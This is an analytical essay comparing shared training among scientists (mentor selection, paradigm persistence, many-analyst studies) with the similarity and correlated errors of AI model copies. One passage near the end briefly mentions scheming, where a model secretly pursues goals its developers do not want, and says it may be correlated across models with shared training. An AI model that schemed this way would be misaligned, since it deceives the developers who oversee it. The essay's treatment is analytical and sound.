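A study of graduates alone can't distinguish training that changes many students' minds from training that changes none. Suppose a field has two schools of thought of equal size. If 80% of students join a mentor from the school they already favour, and nobody changes sides, then 80% of graduates agree with their mentor. The result is the same if students join mentors at random, so that half disagree with their mentor at first, and training then converts 60% of those who disagree.

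The data from Liénard and colleagues show signs of selection. A trainee's two mentors were more alike than other pairs at the same distance in the academic family tree, which suggests that trainees pick a second mentor who is similar to the first. The measure of similarity to the postdoctoral mentor also leaves out joint papers and anything after the end of training. The remaining papers are presumably mostly the trainee's earlier work under someone else, so any resemblance to the postdoctoral mentor's work must mostly have existed before the two began working together.

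Pierre Azoulay, Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart found a way to reduce the problem in a 2017 study of young biomedical scientists. They reasoned that people choose each other for a few traits and get others they didn't consider. A postdoc may pick a mentor for the research topic and the city, without thinking about whether the mentor files patents. If postdocs with patenting mentors later patent more, the habit probably came from the mentor. Azoulay and his colleagues found that they did, after weighting the data to make postdocs with and without patenting mentors otherwise similar. This is some of the best evidence that scientists absorb habits they didn't seek out. Its main weakness is that some postdocs may have been interested in business from the start without their records showing it.

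Two studies of other professions separate training from other influences in different ways. In 2014, Candice Chen and her colleagues examined how much American doctors spent on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Hospitals in some regions order far more tests and treatments than hospitals elsewhere. Doctors who had done their residency, the years of hospital training after medical school, in a high-spending region went on to spend more than those trained in low-spending regions, even when they later practised in similar places, so they weren't only copying their current colleagues. The difference was largest among recently trained doctors and faded among those with many years in practice. That could mean the effect of training wears off, but the study compared doctors of different ages rather than following the same doctors over time. Doctors who like to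 order tests may also prefer to train where testing is common, and the study's design can't rule this out.

Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared the decisions of US federal judges before and after a short course in economics, which many judges attended between the 1970s and the 1990s. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled more often against government regulators and gave longer prison sentences. Courts assign cases largely at random, so a change in the kinds of cases judges heard probably doesn't explain these results. Differences between judges who chose to attend and those who didn't can't explain why the same judge decided differently afterward, although some judges might have chosen to attend when they were already warming to economics.

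Neither study is about scientists. Judges have to rule even when nothing will ever show whether they were right, and doctors often can't tell whether an extra test helped. In at least some fields, scientists get clearer corrections from experiments, so training might influence them less. But the judges' course lasted only weeks, while a doctorate takes years and starts when people have far less experience. If a short course can change how senior judges decide cases, a doctorate probably has some effect on how young scientists judge evidence.

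### How a false paradigm survives

Whether scientists are alike because of training or selection matters less for a field than for a single student. In 2018, George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat published a model in which a mistaken paradigm (a field's basic picture of how things work) can persist because the people who hold it choose their successors.

In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, tenured scientists decide which younger scientists get permanent jobs, and favour candidates who share their paradigm. The evidence works against this bias. Akerlof and Michaillat call the strength of the evidence its "power", a term from statistics, and define it as the chance that an unbiased committee would reject a candidate who holds the false paradigm.

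A simplified version shows what happens. Let f be the share of tenured scientists who hold the false paradigm. Suppose that everyone trains the same number of students, that students hold their teacher's paradigm, and that one randomly chosen senior scientist judges each candidate. A candidate with the true paradigm gets a job with probability t, plus a bonus b if the judge agrees with it. A candidate with the false paradigm gets the same bonus from a like-minded judge but loses d because of the evidence. Their average chances are

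- true paradigm: t + b(1 − f)
- false paradigm: t − d + bf

The false paradigm gains ground whenever its candidates do better, which happens when

f > 1/2 + d/(2b)

If t = 0.4, b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. If 60% of senior scientists hold the false paradigm, its candidates succeed 48% of the time and their rivals 52%, so its share falls to 58% in the next generation. If 80% hold it, its candidates succeed 54% of the time and their rivals 46%, so its share rises to 82% even though the evidence is the same.

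If the evidence is strong enough that d is larger than b, the threshold is above 100% and the false paradigm loses ground however many people hold it. With d = 0.35, its share would fall from 80% to 72% in one generation. In their full model, Akerlof and Michaillat also find that once a false paradigm dominates a field with low power, only an increase in power can start the move towards the true one. Their historical cases suggest that power is low where evidence is scarce or where scientists are reluctant to use the evidence they have when deciding whom to promote.

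The bias towards one's own side is realistic. Teplitskiy and colleagues found a gap between rejection rates of 7.1% and 20.4%, which roughly indicates the size of the bias, although less is at stake in a review than in a hiring decision and a co-author isn't always an ally. The assumption that students never abandon their teacher's paradigm is more doubtful. If a tenth of the students who learn the false paradigm switch to the true one before they apply for jobs, the false paradigm's share falls from 80% to 75% with the original weak evidence, and keeps falling. If only 2% switch, its share rises to 81%.

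Whether a field can correct itself may therefore depend on how many students give up the basic assumptions they were taught. The studies of research topics don't measure this, because a student can change topics and keep all of the mentor's assumptions.

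## How far do scientists with the same training still disagree?

Scientists with the same training still disagree a great deal. When researchers in one discipline analyse the same data to answer the same question, some find a large effect, some find none, and a few find an effect in the opposite direction. Their recorded expertise and beliefs explain little of this variation. But scientists who disagree about many details can still share a wrong assumption.

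### One data set, many teams

Two published studies usually differ in their data, question and methods, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give separate teams the same data and question, and each team chooses its own methods.

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' answers, reported as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, the lowest answer means roughly that dark-skinned players were 11% less likely to get one, and the highest that they were nearly three times as likely. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. Silberzahn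 and colleagues concluded that such variation may be difficult to avoid even among honest experts.

The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) disagree. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, they say they think the teams got different answers mainly because they understood the question differently. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could be about whether these players get more cards overall, or whether they get more than light-skinned players who play in the same position and foul as often. When Auspurg and Brüderl chose one precise meaning and reanalysed the data, the results stayed within a narrow range. So some of the apparent disagreement about evidence may be about what to measure. Still, interpreting a vague question is a normal part of research, and the teams' shared training didn't lead them to interpret this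 one the same way.

The spread also appears outside social science. In one brain-imaging study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one data set, and no two prepared the images in the same way, according to the review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. In ecology, Gould and colleagues (2025) gave two data sets to 174 teams in *Same data, different analysts*. The teams used one to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they compete with more siblings. On average they found that nestlings do, but estimates ranged from a strong effect to almost none. For the effect of grass cover on the number of eucalyptus seedlings, most estimates were near zero, but a few were far from it. How far a team's result lay from the average was not strongly related to the variables it chose or to other scientists' ratings of its methods.

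### What the immigration study could explain

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough attempt to find out why teams disagree, in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams and gave them the same survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To remove the usual reasons for biasing results, they promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, and asked each team to submit its plan before running its models.

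About 58% of the teams' 1,253 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

The organisers had measured the researchers' statistical skill, knowledge of the topic, attitude to immigration and prior belief in the hypothesis. These traits explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the estimates. The design choices that the organisers recorded explained another 2.6%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Research into why identical twins differ has also left most of the differences unexplained.

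The 95.2% figure overstates how much of the disagreement between teams was unexplained, because it includes differences among the estimates of a single team. The average team submitted 17.5 models, often one for each of several survey questions. For differences between teams, the unexplained share was 82.4%. Those unexplained differences may still come from the teams' choices. In a later simulation, which Borjas and Breznau describe in the paper discussed below, single choices explained little, but combinations of choices explained much more. With only 71 teams and more than a hundred recorded choices, the original study had too little data to identify which combinations mattered.

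Critics also questioned whether the results were so far apart. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the data contained several measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

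Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, make the stronger objection that nearly all the teams' estimates were very small. In 90% of them, a one-unit rise in immigration changed public support by less than 0.037 standard deviations in either direction. The data set was so large that even tiny effects could be statistically significant, so teams could disagree about whether an effect existed while agreeing that it was very small. Mathur and colleagues also estimate that, after removing statistical error, 90% of the underlying effects would lie within 0.014 standard deviations of zero. This range may be too narrow, because teams that analyse the same survey share much of its sampling error, which can therefore explain less of the difference between their estimates than it could between estimates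 from separate surveys.

The teams therefore disagreed widely about the sign of the effect and what to conclude from it, but much less about its size. The agreement about size may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a policy will do serious harm.

### Did political views affect the results?

Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and found a link. Before the analysis began, the researchers had stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to class 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration.

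The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of only 0.033. The extremes differed more. Among anti-immigration teams, 11.9% of estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% among pro-immigration teams. After Borjas and Breznau allowed for the teams' disciplines, skill, experience and size, the gap in average estimates grew to 0.085, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.15. (They constructed and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper, so this gap can't be compared directly with the range that Mathur and colleagues report.)

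Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. One was whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the yearly inflow. Borjas and Breznau think the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it compared teams while holding their design choices constant, which would hide any influence political views have on results through those choices.

Auspurg and Brüderl, who had criticised the conclusions drawn from the football study, objected again. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces the published numbers but argues that they depend on how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that some teams had a discipline category to themselves. A statistical control for such a category fits its one team exactly,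 so that team can't affect the estimate for political views. The coding effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

They also distrust an effect that is close to zero in the raw data and appears only after adjustment. Borjas and Breznau say they adjust because a discipline may shape both its members' politics and their methods, but that doesn't explain why the adjustment makes the gap so much larger.

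In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, they also argue that their critics may have a bias of their own, because the critics have checked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable. That is possible, but people who check others' work may also pick studies that already look weak.

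The two sides reached opposite answers from the same data. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of political views in 88% of 883 models, using a looser threshold for significance than usual. According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 alternatives. The result is fragile whether or not the coding was an error, because it can disappear when four more teams are counted. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. In their preferred model, political views and all the other team characteristics together explained only about 7% of the variance, and in City Journal they describe the average effect of the skew as small.

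### From a discipline to a laboratory

The analysts in these studies had learned their profession from many different mentors. Those in the immigration study also came from different disciplines: 46% had a background in sociology and 25% in political science. The studies show that results vary widely among people with a common professional training, but not how much they would vary among people from one laboratory.

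In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a many-analyst study in epidemiology, the only two analysts who used log-binomial regression worked at the same institute. This is a small clue that institutes may have traditions their members follow even when nobody tells them which method to use. But two people are too few to establish this, and sharing an institute isn't the same as sharing a mentor.

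A better test would recruit several former students from each of many laboratories and have them analyze the same data separately. Researchers could then calculate the correlation between results from the same laboratory, as twin studies do for pairs of twins. If the correlation were 0.3, the expected gap between two former students of one laboratory would still be 84% of the gap between two scientists in the discipline who trained in different laboratories. If it were 0.9, the gap would be 32% as large. No published study appears to have measured this correlation.

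### Wide scatter can hide a shared error

Members of a laboratory could disagree widely and still share a blind spot. Any error they share shifts all their answers to a question by the same amount, so unlike their individual errors, it doesn't affect how far apart the answers are.

Suppose 71 teams answer a series of questions, and the errors specific to each team have a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how many independent teams the 71 are equivalent to if their shared error is small, medium or large.

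| Standard deviation of the shared error | Error correlation | Effective number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

On any single question, the teams' answers would look equally scattered in all three cases. A many-analyst study of one question with an unknown answer therefore can't measure error correlation, however many teams take part. Measuring it would require many questions whose answers the organisers could check, as Danchev and colleagues did for published claims about drugs and genes.

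The immigration study had several possible sources of shared error. All the teams relied on the same survey. Countries with many immigrants also differ from other countries in ways that the data may not record, which could bias every team's estimates in the same direction. Before doing their own analysis, all the teams also had to reproduce a published finding of no effect. Borjas and Breznau suspect that this task influenced the estimates, which cluster around zero whatever the teams' politics.

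A shared political leaning could be another source, because pro-immigration teams greatly outnumbered anti-immigration ones. By Borjas and Breznau's adjusted figures, however, this imbalance would raise the average of all the teams only about 0.005 above that of the moderate teams. The few anti-immigration teams were further from the moderates, so they nearly offset the more numerous pro-immigration teams. These figures can't reveal an error that the moderate teams shared with everyone else.

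Peer review might not catch such an error either. Participants rated descriptions of one another's designs without seeing the results, and gave the moderate teams the highest scores on average. Borjas and Breznau warn that a conventional design isn't necessarily less biased, and that an unusual one may be closer to the truth. If the reviewers learned the same conventions as the teams, they approve of a design partly because it looks familiar.

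### What loosens a shared training?

Seeing other people's results doesn't seem to be enough to change how researchers work. The teams in the immigration study could revise their preferred models at any time, even after the organisers revealed everyone's results. No team chose to, although some results changed after the organisers found mistakes in the code. The teams' choice not to revise is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to change their methods, because they were already sure of co-authorship and had little to gain from revising.

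Liénard and colleagues found that trainees who combined the subjects of two dissimilar mentors, which they call "intellectual synthesis", were more likely to go on to train others. The pattern has held for at least 40 years and appeared in both neuroscience and the other life sciences.

The effect was modest compared with that of the mentors' own records. The difference between the two mentors' subjects contributed only about a fifth as much to the model's fit as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained per decade. Liénard and colleagues also tested whether the successful trainees had just moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving field, and found no sign of it.

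There are other possible explanations for this result. Two mentors in different fields know different people, so their trainee may hear about more jobs. Students who are already good at combining ideas may also choose such mentors. More importantly, the study measured whether trainees stayed in research, not whether their outlook changed. Trainees with two dissimilar mentors tended to stay in research, which is what we would expect if the second mentor weakened the first one's influence, but it isn't direct evidence of that.

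New people can change a field even if nobody already in it changes their mind. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist increased by roughly 8%. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

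Early deaths are mostly unrelated to how a field is developing, so they give better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of students who chose their own mentors. The study suggests that outsiders with useful ideas had stayed away while the leading scientist was alive. Their arrival changed which ideas the field pursued, but an 8% increase is far too small to mean that they took over the field. The study also doesn't show that the leading scientist's former collaborators changed their views.

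In both studies, new approaches came with new training or new people, not just a new assignment. The study of an economics course that changed how American judges decided cases is a closer test of new training, because it compared the same judges before and after. But none of these studies gave scientists a new assignment while keeping their mentors and colleagues the same, so they can't show that assignments make no difference. The dispute over continental drift suggests that assignments sometimes matter, since geologists' own field work seems to have shaped how they judged the evidence. An assignment that brings years of new observations may change a scientist's standards in a way that a week on a different problem would not.

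## Where does the comparison with AI copies fail?

Copies of an AI model begin to diverge after they have learned nearly everything, so they start work with the same vocabulary and the same beliefs about chemistry, including the mistaken ones. Identical twins begin to diverge before they have learned any of this. Scientists from one laboratory are a closer match to copies in this respect, because training passes on actual content, but each of them had a long life before joining the laboratory. Some of these differences make copies more alike than the human evidence suggests, and others could make them more different.

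### Matching the parts

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to list, so the genome must hold rules for growing it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap between the genome's size and the wiring's complexity at a factor of a million or more. The closest thing to a genome in AI is a model's architecture (the layout of its network) together with its training recipe (the procedure that sets the weights). The code for both is tiny compared with the resulting weights. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) similarly describes evolution as setting a network's starting state so that it will learn well, and learning as shaping it from there.

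The other parts then match up as follows:

| People | AI models |
|---|---|
| Genome | Architecture and training recipe |
| Growth, childhood and education | One training run |
| Adult brain, with everything it has learned | Weights |
| A briefing or a stretch of work | Context |
| Identical twins | Two training runs from one recipe |
| One adult, duplicated this morning | Two copies |

The AI equivalent of identical twins is a pair of training runs that follow the same recipe but end with different weights. If the runs use different training text, they are like twins raised apart. If they use the same text and differ only in their random seeds, they are like twins raised together, although even those twins don't hear all the same sentences.

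Nothing like copying has ever happened to a person. If a machine duplicated a forty-year-old chemist one morning, both chemists would remember the same childhood and lectures, and both would get the same formula wrong. They would also share the accidents of growth that make twins differ, because those all happened before the duplication. By evening, they would differ by one day of experience.

Even this matching is loose in places, because a genome carries more than a training recipe does. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. An untrained network can do nothing comparable. *The Genomic Code* (2024) likewise contrasts each new model, which starts from random weights, with each organism, which inherits a compressed model that evolution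 has already built. The genome therefore falls somewhere between a training recipe and a set of weights.

The duplicated chemist also becomes a worse comparison over time, because both chemists' brains would keep changing while an AI copy's weights stay the same. After a year, one chemist might speak Portuguese and the other might have given up chemistry.

### A rival way to match them

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that training corresponds to evolution and context to a person's lifetime. Evolution and training are both slow, and both compress a vast amount of experience, evolution into DNA and training into weights. Both can also lose old abilities while adding new ones, as when fine-tuning a model on one skill ruins another. People, by contrast, can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, and so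 can a model when it has these in its context. If Buckman is right, the comparison with twins holds, because copies share the equivalent of DNA and differ in what they experience afterward.

Buckman himself raises two objections. Large language models have more numbers in their weights than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. A reader of his essay replies that the first difference proves little, since a much smaller network could probably do the same work.

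The objection about the newborn is harder to answer, at least for anyone who wants to predict how alike copies will be. Unlike a baby, a model may already lean toward one answer about whether a drug affects a gene before it reads its first instruction, and every copy leans the same way. On Buckman's view, copies would be like twins born with the same complete education. Nobody has studied such twins, so the twin correlations wouldn't carry over to copies even if he is right about how training works.

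His view becomes more useful as contexts grow, because a copy that has spent months on one project and still has all its notes has a good deal of information that other copies lack. Only experiments on models can settle how much of a copy's answer comes from its weights and how much from what it has read since training.

### Why copies may be more alike than the human cases suggest

Copies share particular mistakes as well as a tendency to make them. Suppose an old handbook gives the wrong melting point for a compound, and one chemist in ten has learned it. Among a thousand chemists, the 900 or so who have the right figure will outvote the rest. Now suppose a model also had a one-in-ten chance of picking up the wrong figure during training. If it did, all thousand copies will have the wrong figure, and none will give the right one unless sampling or a document in context corrects some of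 them. An individual's error rate is 10% in both cases, but the majority's is close to zero for the chemists and 10% for the copies.

Twins who grew up apart are more like the chemists in this respect. Their genes may make both careless readers, but each had to come across the handbook separately.

Copies also lose their differences more easily. In the simple model of divergence used for twins, each period multiplies the existing difference by m. Clearing a copy's context amounts to setting m to zero.

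Notes can preserve differences between copies that clearing the context would erase. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that, without further training, a shared memory is the main or only place where an AI's knowledge, plans and goals can develop. Whether copies drift apart over several months therefore depends partly on whether they share a notebook. If each copy keeps its own notes, differences can build up for as long as the notes survive.

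Shared documents can make copies more alike in a way that has no human counterpart. Two people who read the same report bring different memories to it and notice different things, whereas two copies that begin with the same text perform practically the same internal computations on it. If a laboratory gives every copy the same ten-page briefing and then a different instruction, the copies in effect don't begin to differ until after page ten. Putting the different instruction first changes how each copy processes all ten pages, though it doesn't guarantee that they will draw different conclusions.

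Letting copies choose their own reading may not make them differ much. Separated twins may both ask for books, but their local libraries may stock different ones. Two copies that need background on the same problem can write nearly the same search query, send it to the same search engine and use the same weights to judge the results.

### Why copies could be more different

A child learns to speak and reason from one life's experience, while a language model learns from text by a huge number of people, many of whom disagreed. It has to predict what either a creationist or a geneticist would write next. One set of weights may therefore be able to produce a wider range of views than one person could hold or imitate.

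In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit writes that the same weights can produce a helpful assistant or a wise squirrel in a fairy tale, depending on a line in the context. With some further training, they could also produce a sneaky, mischievous character. People can play different characters too, as actors do, or spies who live under a false identity for decades. But people's motives usually stay stable while they play a role, and Kulveit thinks it is a mistake to expect the same stability from AI systems, whose behaviour depends heavily on context.

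Two personas can also differ more than any two upbringings researchers have studied. Even Segal's separated Chinese twins, some of whom were raised in different countries, all grew up in the same decades. A copy can reason like a medieval physician in one context and like an insurance statistician in another.

How much this difference matters depends on whether the persona changes what the copy gets right and wrong. Kulveit gives the example of a character who believes that he is terrible at arithmetic. The underlying model can add two-digit numbers, but the character will get the sums wrong. A persona can therefore hide an ability, and Kulveit thinks it can also bring out one that the usual character doesn't use. But it can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. If a model has learned the wrong melting point and nothing that contradicts it, the physician and the statistician will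 both get it wrong, even though they write very differently.

Designers also have far more control over copies' contexts than anyone has over a childhood. Measured differences in twins' experiences predicted little about how the twins would differ, but families don't arrange their children's experiences to produce a particular disagreement. Designers can tell half of the copies to assume that a hypothesis is false and look for the best evidence against it, or give each copy a different part of the literature. They can also assign these contexts at random, so that hidden differences between the copies aren't mistaken for effects of the contexts. Twin researchers couldn't randomly assign children to adoptive homes.

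Developers can also edit the weights, for example by fine-tuning one copy on the papers of one school of thought and another on those of its rivals. This would be more like sending the duplicated chemists to different laboratories for several years. The resulting models would no longer strictly be copies, but they would still share most of their training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* argues that problems such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, are more correlated between models with a shared training history. That is a reasonable expectation, but the post doesn't measure it.

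### Aspens, apple trees and fungi

Kulveit's title refers to Pando, a grove of quaking aspens in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't bring down the others, so each seems to be a separate tree. Yet by some estimates the whole grove, at 6,600 tons, is the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit uses it to show that "how many individuals are there?" can have several reasonable answers, and he thinks the same is true of AI systems. We could count each conversation, each set of weights or a whole family of models as one AI.

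Pando is less helpful for predicting whether copies will make the same mistakes. Its trunks share genes but nothing learned, so in this respect they resemble twins. The trunks are also physically connected through their roots, whereas copies don't pass discoveries to each other through the weights. Copies that share a notebook are more like the grove, while those that work separately are more like cuttings from one aspen planted in different places, a case Kulveit also raises.

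An AI character might be moved to a different model, which has no equivalent among twins or scientists. Grafting apple trees is a closer comparison. Growers attach a branch of one variety to the roots of another, producing one tree with two sets of genes. Kulveit expects that, with enough data, a developer could similarly fine-tune a different model to carry on an existing AI character fairly faithfully. If so, how an AI talks is weak evidence about which weights it runs on. AIs that talk alike may have different weights and different blind spots, and copies may talk in opposite ways.

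Kulveit also compares AI models from different companies to mushrooms, which look separate above the ground but can belong to one fungal network underneath. These models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, and some of the same attacks work on them. He offers the comparison only as an occasionally useful way to think. Still, because the models' training overlaps, replacing some of the copies with another company's model may not add one that was trained independently.

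He also compares copies that argue with each other to a person fencing with a toothpick in each hand. When he tried this, he found it hard to produce a real fight because each hand had too much information about what the other was going to do. Copies in separate contexts are better opponents because neither can see the other's plans. But each can guess the other's next move by working out what it would do itself, and neither is likely to attack an assumption that both take for granted.

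### No natural population of minds

Copies have no obvious group of strangers to be compared with, and the choice of group can change their "twin correlation" a great deal. Turning the gap formula around gives

r = 1 − (gap between copies / gap between strangers)²

Suppose that we score how cautious an answer is, and that two copies with different assignments differ by 6 points on average. The strangers' gaps in this table are invented to show the effect:

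| Strangers | Average gap between strangers | Correlation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Other training runs from the same recipe | 7 | 0.27 |
| Models from different companies | 12 | 0.75 |
| People | 17 | 0.88 |

The copies are the same in every row, but readers will think they are barely related if the reported correlation is 0.27 and nearly identical if it is 0.88.

It is also unclear how to count the members of a population of AI models. Each person counts once, but one model may have a million copies running while another has ten. If we count every running copy, and nine in ten belong to the same model, then about four in five randomly chosen pairs will be copies of each other. These random pairs, which take the place of strangers in the comparison, would then be so alike that pairs known to be copies would hardly stand out.

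The share of differences that goes with a model's weights will also depend on how much the contexts vary, just as heritability depends on how much environments vary. Twin researchers take whatever range of homes their society provides, but copies have no comparable range of ordinary contexts, because the experimenter chooses them. If all the contexts are short and bland, the weights will seem to determine almost everything. With extreme personas, the gap between copies might grow to 20 points. If we still used models from different companies as strangers, with a gap of 12 points, the formula would give −1.8, which is impossible for a correlation. This is because the formula assumes that the members of each pair are spread out in the same way as the strangers, and these copies would be spread out more.

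The best population to compare copies with depends on the decision. A laboratory should compare them with other models if it is choosing between a thousand copies and a mixture of models, and with people if it is choosing between copies and human researchers. If it only wants to know whether the copies will correct each other's mistakes, it can measure their error correlation without a population of strangers, though the result will still depend on which questions it asks the copies.

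### What laboratories have that copies lack

Scientists who trained together had different lives beforehand. They had different schoolteachers, and may have come from different countries or started in different subjects. By the time they join a laboratory, they have spent more than twenty years acquiring knowledge and habits that their mentor never taught them. So a student who once repaired an instrument may notice that the mentor is wrong about it. AI copies can draw only on their common training and what somebody puts in their contexts.

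Scientists also go through selection during their careers. Some leave research, and those who stay can be more alike or less alike than the original students were. Copies go through no such selection, so each copy is as typical as any other.

Developers do select among models, comparing versions and releasing the ones they prefer. But this changes the weights that all the copies will have, so it can remove a flaw from every copy at once or give them all the same new one.

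Beliefs also spread differently among copies. In the simplified model of how a false paradigm survives, a field could recover if enough students gave up what their teachers had taught them. A copy may also change its answer after reading strong evidence, but later copies will start with the old belief unless they receive that evidence or the first copy's notes. Changes of mind therefore don't add up over generations as they can among scientists. However, a developer who finds the mistake can correct it in every future copy through further training, which no scientific field can do for all its members.

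### Asking one person twice

If a copy is like a duplicate of one adult, then one person answering the same question more than once is a closer human comparison than twins or colleagues, because the same brain, with the same education, produces every answer. Fiechter and Kornell's volunteers did this with questions about asterisks.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) and report repeating it with Belgian students. In both studies, people answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then had to give a second, different guess to each question, some immediately and others three weeks later. The table shows the average squared error, so a guess 20 percentage points off counts as 400.

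| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every group, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced the squared error by 8% in Vul and Pashler's immediate group and 18% in their delayed group. In the repetition, the reductions were 8% and 10%. Waiting increased the gain over the first guess only in the original study, and the gain over the second guess only in the repetition. Steegen and colleagues describe the evidence that waiting helps as mixed.

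These figures also show how much of the error came back the second time. If the guesses have squared errors E₁ and E₂, and S is the part they have in common, then the squared error of their average is

(E₁ + E₂ + 2S) / 4

For Vul and Pashler's immediate group, S is about 420, or 70% of the squared error of a typical guess. For their delayed group, it is 55%. In the replication, the figures are 80% for the immediate group and 69% for the delayed group. If further guesses behaved like these, averaging any number of one person's guesses would still leave more than half of the squared error.

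### One person or two?

A much larger study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), compared asking one person again with asking somebody else. It analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from competitions that a Dutch casino chain held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors to each casino guessed how many artificial pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a large transparent container. The true numbers ranged from 12,564 to 23,363, and the closest guess won €100,000 or a share of it. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once.

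Averaging one player's guesses improved accuracy, but the benefit soon levelled off. The average of five guesses by one person was about as accurate as the average of single guesses by 1.4 to 1.7 people. Ten guesses were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.0 people, and an unlimited number would have been equivalent to 1.6 to 2.1. Some of this gain arose because players' later guesses were better. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed that effect, an unlimited number of guesses by one person was equivalent to only about 1.5 people.

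Their explanation divides the error of each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error common to everybody, u is the player's own lasting bias, and v is noise that changes from one guess to the next. Let τ² be the variance of u across players and σ² the variance of v. Averaging unlimited guesses by one person removes v and leaves a squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging single guesses by T people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. Setting the two equal gives

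T = 1 + σ²/τ²

The players' lasting biases varied about twice as much as their noise, so T was about 1.5. The formula has the same form as the ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number of judges, but its correlation comes from comparing players on one question, so it leaves out any error they all made. That shared error was large in 2015. Combining 407,622 guesses with an average suited to such skewed numbers gave an estimate that was 86% too high and more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

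An AI copy's error has the same three parts: any error that all models share, errors specific to its model, and a part that varies with the copy's sampling and context. Adding copies of one model reduces only the varying part. Adding other models also reduces the errors specific to each model, but neither method removes an error that all models make. If models resembled the casino's visitors, averaging the answers of an unlimited number of copies of one model would be about as accurate as averaging single answers from one and a half different models.

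Delay makes one person's guesses more useful, at least in this study. Two guesses that a player entered together correlated at more than 0.8, while guesses several weeks apart correlated at about 0.5. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, even with unlimited time between guesses, one person's guesses would be worth at most as much as guesses from two people. This is probably the fairer figure for copies, because a fresh copy has no earlier answer to remember.

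The result also holds for a task in which each answer is either right or wrong. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, asked 113 people whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Everyone took the test three times in one session. People got 81.8% right the first time. Combining one person's three answers raised this to 84.0%, and combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5%, a gain three times as large. Individuals were far from consistent, getting only 65.5% of the pairs right all three times. In a second experiment, with about a week between tests, the gain from asking one person again was not clearly larger.

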